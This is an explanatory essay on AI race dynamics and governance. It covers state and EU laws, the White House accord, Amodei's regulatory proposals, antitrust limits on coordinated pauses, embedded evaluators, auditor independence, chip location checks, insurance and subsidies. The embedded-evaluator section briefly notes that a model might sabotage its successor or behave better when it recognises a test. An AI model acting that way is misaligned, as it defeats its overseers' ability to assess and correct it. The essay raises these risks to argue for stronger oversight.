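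Buterin objects to the reasoning behind the race because he holds that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Every company and country can believe that it is the good one and must get ahead of the bad ones, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. He concludes that Alexander's plan, though more thoughtfully described, is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls to win.

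Competition does not weaken this objection, because the objection concerns what happens when all the competitors think alike. Stopping unilaterally passes Buterin's test, since if every developer did it, all of them would stop. An assurance contract also passes, because if every developer signs, every developer pauses. A promise to pause only after everyone else has paused fails even if the company making it has good intentions, because if every developer made that promise, none would pause.

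## Can one set of rules bind every developer, and can it be checked?

An assurance contract binds only the developers that sign it, while a law can also bind those that would have refused, if it applies to them and someone can check whether they comply. By December 2026, the leading American developers faced two state laws, a European law and a voluntary accord with the White House.

### Who must do what

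| | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
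| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers | Largely the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Document the model and respect copyright opt-outs. For the most powerful, also test, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
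| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies that signed it | Set up internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors that the companies hire | None |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

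The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the companies have now accepted. By 31 December each should have formed its safety team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with one who starts work in the summer.

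These rules remove some of the penalty for restraint. Every large American developer now has to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, so a careful one no longer loses ground by doing so. The European law goes furthest, because it also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks they find. It covers foreign companies, and its fines grow with the size of the company. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its revenue rate from the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of three percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at that rate.

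None of the four limits how fast a company may improve its models, which is why Gan's model predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. Under the Californian law, a start-up with revenue below $500 million must report on its new models and on incidents but needs no safety plan. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is also exempt from the safety plan, however many chips it owns. The law does not cover a developer at all if it builds a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal by Anthropic to eventually replace such thresholds with capability tests, since the computing power needed for a dangerous model is likely to fall.

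Chinese developers did not sign the Accord. An American state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or customers in that state. The EU can at least bar Chinese developers from its market, but several of them publish their models' weights, and the Commission cannot recall copies that Europeans have already downloaded.

### A law that enforces each company's own promises

Senate Bill 53 contains no minimum standard of safety. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to subjects such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The company decides how many assessors to use and how often. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company fails to comply with its own framework.

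Suppose Alder's framework promises three months of outside testing before every release, while Birch's promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after two weeks of tests, only Alder has broken the law. Alder would still be in breach if it tested for ten weeks, five times as long as Birch, so a lawyer would advise it to promise less.

The law also makes that easy for Alder. A company may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the Californian law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as voluntary. Two months later it dropped the voluntary policy's pledge to pause. Even in a voluntary policy, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements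 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

A complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 fits this pattern. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by any such model, and that the company had not put them in place. Fortune reported that OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI read the requirement as covering only models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

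The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had written the requirement down. A rival with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without giving critics a specific commitment to cite. OpenAI's easiest fix was to narrow the wording. Still, one complaint can't show that companies are writing weaker plans because of the law, and OpenAI had published its framework before the law existed.

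A good argument for enforcing voluntary promises is that penalties for breaking them give rivals and customers more reason to believe them, which helps a company that wants others to hold back. But a $1 million penalty is too small to make anyone much more confident. It also gives a large company little reason to avoid ambitious promises, so enforcement probably discourages them more through lawsuits and bad publicity than through the fine.

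A minimum standard would solve the problem, because Birch could no longer avoid liability by promising nothing. In Europe, companies also write their own safety frameworks, but the AI Act itself requires them to assess and reduce serious risks, so a vague framework is no defence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes American requirements that go beyond those of California and New York, including regular reports on a developer's overall risks and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. The Decoder describes a version in which developers would report at least every six months.

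### Amodei's plan for a common rule

Dario Amodei's proposals became more demanding during 2026. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and said that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of one that failed safety tests. In September he proposed three steps that would also govern the speed of development:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, and governments require this of companies that do not volunteer.
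2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

In November Amodei turned the first two steps into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Risk assessments would begin when a company starts training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or third parties they license would do the testing.

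Michael Parekh, who writes an AI industry newsletter, points out that these powers would let an agency stop a training run as well as a release, even without an imminent danger. He says this is close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

Amodei had considered two methods for the last principle. The government could cap the computing power that a company spends on improving its models, or it could stop any model that crosses a capability threshold before the company has matching safeguards. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. If Alder has its safeguards ready and Birch does not, Alder can continue and gain ground while Birch waits, whereas a cap on computing power would slow both equally.

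But a cap is easier to check, because an inspector can count chips and hours, while judging capabilities and safeguards takes expertise and can go wrong. A developer can also gain from a test that understates what its model can do. The choice depends on whether an agency could judge safeguards well enough to be trusted with the decision.

### How the other companies answered

The other leading companies endorsed the September essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too.

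David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeals would look like an attempt to capture the regulators.

Anthropic responded on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had postponed the main training of its next models from November to January and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is real restraint if Anthropic was otherwise ready to start, but outsiders cannot confirm that it was. One day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

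Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay later the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the essay's central idea as a limit, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Parekh notes that the essay includes no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement. OpenAI's earlier *A blueprint for a federal framework* was clearer about who should decide, arguing that democratic governments, not any one company, should determine the rules. The two companies therefore agree that there should be a common rule, but only Anthropic has proposed an agency that could stop a company from training.

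The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* argues that public agreement is unlikely to produce a slowdown, partly because investors are pressing both companies not to slow down. Shares in AI companies fell in the days after the September essay.

### Competition law

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said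 that their rivals would force them to cut corners.

Some kinds of cooperation do not carry this risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. These leave each company free to release what it likes, so a court would probably weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Felstead worries that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from plainly useful cooperation. An article in Lawfare makes the same point and gives a coordinated pause as the most acute case, because the companies would be agreeing to withhold their most valuable products.

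*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of such a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause, submit to a single auditor whose findings would stop them all, or be required by law to pause. The collective agreement is the most exposed to antitrust law. A legal requirement is the safest for the companies, because they would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal. They can also lobby for that statute together, since American law protects joint petitions to the government.

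Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. They can both be right, because each company may slow down alone, admit evaluators and publish its methods without anyone's permission. The legal problem starts when one company agrees to slow down on the condition that another does too.

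### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration is the most obvious source of that support, but it has preferred working with the companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance explained at the signing of the Accord (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

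Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Parekh expects them to introduce broad AI legislation, which would still need the president's signature. A federal law that replaced stricter state laws with milder rules would put American developers on equal terms with one another but leave everyone else less protected. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, while the administration has tried to curtail state AI laws.

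Competition from China limits how far any American rule could go. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. He listed possible international agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

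The two governments have begun with something smaller than any of these. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, so it does little to test whether China would accept a common rule. It might still help each side learn to trust the other's reports.

### What an embedded evaluator can see

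Any limit on internal training depends on someone seeing what a company does while it is still developing a model. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A model already in use inside a company might sabotage its successor before an outsider has seen either. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and evaluators cannot learn about these procedures from a finished model. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

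Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who does the evaluating. Someone with access to internal tools could watch training in progress and examine an incident while the records are fresh. They could also check whether Anthropic's researchers leave a new model alone for its 14-day waiting period, which outsiders cannot verify.

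Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was giving a team from the non-profit evaluator METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

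*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information. The first large test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

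Readers therefore know how much is missing but cannot check the reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. This is a fair concern, and hiding the details may even slow the race. But a rival deciding whether to hold back wants to know how fast Anthropic is moving, and the redactions conceal something close to that. An evaluator with access to several companies could avoid this problem by telling each company only whether the others were keeping to an agreed limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would shorten how long a company could race undetected. It would also require every company to admit the same evaluator, or evaluators who trust one another's work.

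Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

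Gyges wrote before METR began working inside Anthropic, and the redaction notice shows that METR is willing to tell the public what Anthropic has withheld. The point about authority still holds, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run. Accenture's position is more awkward than METR's because it sells services built on Claude under a partnership it announced with Anthropic in 2025.

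### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Bennett and colleagues found that garages passed more dirty cars when drivers could easily go elsewhere. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to remove that pressure. Large factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

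- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent engineers measured the same chimneys and found that 59 percent of the factories broke it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests they may have made up the numbers.

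Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The difference appeared even among auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so the reform did not simply attract more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

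The experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone, because the factories received both along with the repeat measurements. The factories also had a strong reason to respond to honest reports, since Gujarat's regulator could shut them down, a power that no one has under the Accord.

The Accord lets each company hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's system did before the reform. Anthropic has proposed something closer to Gujarat's reformed system. According to The Decoder, it wants evaluators to have no financial ties to the company they evaluate, and a scheme that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers so that companies can't choose a lenient one. But assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and few organisations can yet judge how a frontier model is trained. Judging whether a model would misbehave is also far less routine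 than measuring smoke, so two honest AI evaluators might disagree even in cases where two honest engineers measuring smoke would agree.

A second evaluator could redo a random share of the first one's tests, even while companies still choose and pay both. The first evaluator would then know that someone might catch an overly generous report, although a company could still pick two lenient firms.

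## How can breaking rules be made to cost more, and keeping them less?

A law that binds every developer still fails if developers can profit from breaking it. According to the deterrence condition, a government can change that by reducing the gain from a violation, catching more violators or raising the penalty. Making the rule cheaper to follow also reduces the gain, because part of what Birch gains by breaking the rule is avoiding the cost that Alder bears.

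### Deleting the model

A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use can pay a fine and keep the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has therefore sometimes made companies delete the model too. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its data, so deleting only the data would leave the company with the benefit.

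The law firm Mintz (2024) describes the first two cases in the table, CyberScoop describes the third, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the two against Amazon.

| Company | Year | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | 2019 | Algorithms derived even partly from data taken illegally from Facebook users |
| Everalbum, a photo-storage app | 2021 | Models developed even partly from illegally collected user data, within 90 days |
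| An education technology company | 2023 | Models built from schoolchildren's data |
| Amazon's Ring, which sells security cameras | 2023 | Algorithms and other products made from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Amazon | 2023 | Children's data, location data and voice recordings |

How strongly this deters depends on how much of the model the developer must delete. In the earlier example, Birch gained 100 by breaking a rule, had a 10 percent chance of being caught and broke even at a penalty of 1,000. If Birch also forfeits the 100 when caught, the break-even penalty only falls to 900. But an order like Everalbum's covers any model built even partly from the data. If the whole model is worth 1,000, a 10 percent chance of losing it cancels the gain of 100 without any fine.

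Deleting a model trained on opted-out websites is a disproportionate penalty. Fan and colleagues found that these sites added little to a model's general performance. A developer that copied them could also lose everything it had built from lawful text.

No frontier model has faced such an order. The FTC's cases concerned privacy and deception, while the largest disputes over frontier models concern copyright, which the owners enforce themselves and may settle for money. The legal basis for these orders is also uncertain. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that most FTC cases end in settlements, which can include remedies that a court might not have granted. A frontier developer could afford to go to court instead of settling.

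The FTC has also become less keen on requiring deletion. Law360 reports that the remedy was common under the agency's former chair, Lina Khan. In 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that no option had been ruled out, but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem". The same day, the FTC announced that it had settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive data practices, without requiring any deletion or payment.

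Ordering a developer to delete a model suits rules about data, but it has no obvious use when a developer refuses a test or uses smuggled chips. It also can't recall a model whose weights are already public. Even when the weights are private, the order has to come before the developer has replaced the model. Anthropic downloaded pirated books in 2021, and by the time it settled the lawsuit over them in 2025, it had replaced its early models several times.

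Having to delete a model trained on forbidden data could destroy a start-up that has only one model, while a large developer could train another. The start-up might not have been careless, if a supplier lied to it about where the data came from. Regulators could limit this damage by reserving deletion for deliberate violations, or by giving a company time to train a replacement without the forbidden data.

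### Finding out what a developer copied

Rights holders cannot sue over copying they never hear about. The EU AI Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template asks them to name the 10 percent of scraped web domains from which they took the most content, and asks small developers to name fewer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a more general description of the datasets.

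A large publisher can look itself up in such a summary, but the summary doesn't show which pages the developer copied or when, so the publisher can't tell whether the copying came before or after its opt-out. Most small websites will not appear in the summary.

Disclosure can also hurt honest developers. After LAION published its lists of image links, a photographer whose picture it had used sued it. A developer that hid its sources would have been harder to sue. The details of Meta's use of pirated books became public through internal messages unsealed in a lawsuit. A summary is therefore likely to expose Alder more than Birch unless the regulator can check it against the company's own records.

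### Paying insiders to speak

Employees often know what those records contain. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks and report them, but it offers no reward for reporting.

Under a bill on chip smuggling, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, whistleblowers could receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and it then went to the House. If someone had exposed Applied Materials under such a scheme, they would have received between $25 million and $76 million of its $252 million settlement.

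The American securities regulator has offered the same percentages since 2011 and has paid out more than $2 billion. This is good evidence that rewards bring people forward, but it doesn't show how many offences they prevent.

Rewards suit export controls best because the fines are large. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30 percent share would be $300,000. Many engineers at leading AI companies own shares worth far more than that, and a scandal could reduce the shares' value. To work for safety testing, rewards would need larger fines or another source of money.

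An employee of a ten-person company can hardly report it anonymously. Answering a false accusation also costs a small company more relative to its size.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check based on signal delay can help to prove where a working chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways to check compliance with export controls and rates only this one as both highly effective and not invasive.

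The check works like this:

1. A "landmark" server in a known place sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, which proves which chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. The message has to go there and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most

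*d* = 300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150*t*

kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that belongs in Malaysia. If it answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds, and about 25 through optical fibre.

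A fast reply can therefore rule out China, but a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because the network may just be congested. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow down the chip's position by combining delays from several servers. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which side of a nearby border a data centre is on.

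Location verification would be harder for smugglers to fool than an inspection. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Dummies couldn't pass this check, because they have no key to sign a reply with. Someone who extracted the key from a real chip could make a computer in Malaysia reply in place of a chip in China, but in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the security specialist James Petrie says that Nvidia's key is part of the chip and very difficult to remove.

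The easiest way to evade a location check is not to respond to it. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, and smugglers can keep a stolen chip from connecting to the landmark servers. Officials then know that something may be wrong, but they still have to send someone to look. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the Bureau of Industry and Security has the resources for these inspections, even if Congress grants the $450 million that the administration requested for 2027.

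Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove where their chips are. It was optional at first, which Tom's Hardware thought might limit its use against smugglers. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, but gave no starting date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that it covers more than 100,000 processors. Megaspeed alone has acquired more than 136,000.

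The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement, but it might not require a location signal. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepts periodic audits, or certificates from an American-based company that controls the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to choose and impose a method. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

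By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who needed to approve, did so on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The chip industry's trade association had called tracking chips "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing, and Foster co-sponsors the bill.

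The burden of location tracking falls on lawful buyers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could give hackers a new way into the chips. Nvidia's tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but a lawful data centre operator in Malaysia has to install and maintain it, while the buyer of a smuggled chip does not. If lawful buyers dislike being tracked, some may prefer a supplier outside the American rules.

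### Penalties that grow with the company

A fixed fine deters a company less as it grows, so the EU AI Act sets its largest fines as a share of revenue. This could work for all three kinds of rule. But if a law uses revenue from the year of the offence, a fast-growing AI developer can break the rule while it is small and pay a small company's fine after it has become large. Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, for example, was about $170 million at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2025, and about $2 billion a year later.

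Revenue is also a poor basis for fining a laboratory that sells nothing. The European ceiling deals with this by allowing a fine of up to €15 million however little a company earns, but this is proportionally much harsher on small firms. A start-up with turnover of €20 million could be fined up to 75 percent of its annual turnover, compared with 3 percent for a large developer, though regulators can choose a smaller fine.

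Exclusion from a market can hurt a company more than a fine, as it did when the driverless-car company Cruise lost its permit in California. AI developers could similarly be banned from the European market or from public contracts. Exclusion suits export controls because a government can cut a buyer off from the goods it misused. Regulators could also enforce testing rules by keeping untested models off the market.

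Large developers with customers elsewhere can survive exclusion more easily than small ones. Anthropic, for example, kept growing after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. That case also shows that a government can use exclusion to punish a company for restraint.

### When insurers act as regulators

A company cannot lose more than it owns, however large the penalty. If Birch has assets of 300 and a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 in damage, it would lose only 3 on average, although the expected harm is 100. Tests that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by 50 but save Birch only 1.5.

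Compulsory insurance could change this. If Birch had to buy cover for up to 5,000, a fair premium would be about 50. An insurer that could see the tests would lower the premium by 25, so Birch would have a reason to spend up to 25 on the tests.

But insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm overall only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, base its premium on its own risks, make it pay part of any loss, or refuse to insure it unless it follows a safety standard.

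Trout expects insurers to be most useful against catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers already press companies to prevent ordinary product failures, as in Tsoy's model, but do little about harm to others. Insurance therefore suits rules on safety testing much better than rules on data consent or export controls.

Insurers that compete for clients are in much the same position as New York's garages. Trout cites critics who have documented insurers charging too little to win business and encouraging clients to comply superficially or hide information. Trout therefore proposes that the law encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover a few major companies for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. No developer could meet the insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

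Such a narrow requirement would spare most start-ups the premiums. Trout thinks it will not happen without legislation. He works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research, and his evidence comes from other industries. The scheme also depends on liability law, because an insurer has no reason to prevent harm that its client would not have to pay for.

### Making permission cheaper

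Compliance costs are easiest to cut for rules about data. Meta gave up on buying book licences partly because many rights belonged to individual authors. Under collective licensing, one organisation sells permission on behalf of many owners and divides the money among them, as music societies do with radio stations. If the fee rose with revenue, this would help small developers most, since they have the fewest lawyers. A flat fee would favour large developers. But under either fee, developers have little reason to buy a licence for books while American courts let them scan second-hand copies.

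Developers can also share the work of finding lawful text. Kandpal and colleagues did this once for the Common Pile, and anyone can now train on the result. A government could also buy access to archives and lend the material only to developers that respect opt-outs. If it gave the material to everyone, Birch would gain as much as Alder, but the text Birch takes without permission would still give it less of an advantage than before.

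A legal safe harbour protects a company from some penalties or procedures if it meets a stated standard. It could suit any of the three areas. American export rules already contain something similar. Approved foreign data centres can receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald note. A large cloud company can meet these requirements more cheaply than a small one. The standard has to be demanding, or the safe harbour will protect companies that do little beyond the paperwork.

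Governments could use public purchasing to reward careful developers without punishing anyone. A health service might buy only models that an independent evaluator has tested, or whose developer can show where the training data came from. Adobe uses its lawful training pictures as a selling point, which suggests that some private customers value this too. If certification cost $1 million, though, it would be a small expense for OpenAI but could keep a careful start-up out of the bidding.

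### Whom to subsidise

A government could also pay part of a developer's costs, and the obvious choice would be the most careful one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show that this can backfire. In their model, rival developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals raises the chance of winning a prize, and a disaster hurts everyone. Each developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

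*p* = *B* × *Xₚ*^*β* and *s* = *A* × *Xₛ*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*),

where *Xₚ* and *Xₛ* are the computing power spent on each, *A* and *B* measure how productive that spending is, and *α* and *β* how well it scales. Safety is expressed as the odds of not causing a disaster. The key quantity is *θ*, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending improves its odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 percent when *θ* is 0.5, but worsens them by 29 percent when *θ* is 2. For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore raises the risk whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

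A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and use its subsidized computing power for safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk, because the developer spends some of it on performance while the race continues.

If the government can afford only a moderate subsidy, the best recipient depends mainly on *θ*. When *θ* is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is safer, because a longer lead puts it under less pressure to cut corners. When *θ* is low and any developer could cause a disaster, helping the less productive one is safer, because it would otherwise neglect safety to keep up. When *θ* is very high, the safest choice in Jensen and colleagues' example was to subsidise nobody.

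How careful a developer is is a less reliable guide to whom to subsidise. Subsidising a developer that believes safety is difficult works if its rivals think safety is far easier and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the gap in beliefs is small, the subsidy can do harm. If the more careful developer is the one that expects to suffer more from a disaster, it is often safer to subsidise its less careful rival. The subsidy makes the rival feel less need to cut corners, and the careful developer will not cut many to keep up.

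These results come from computer calculations over many possible values, not from proofs, and a government would have to guess *θ*. The large subsidy also works by making competition hopeless for everyone else, including small developers that followed every rule. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying an alternative in which developers get cheaper computing power only if they commit to a certain level of safety. That would be fairer to small developers if any of them could apply, but someone would have to check that recipients met their commitments.
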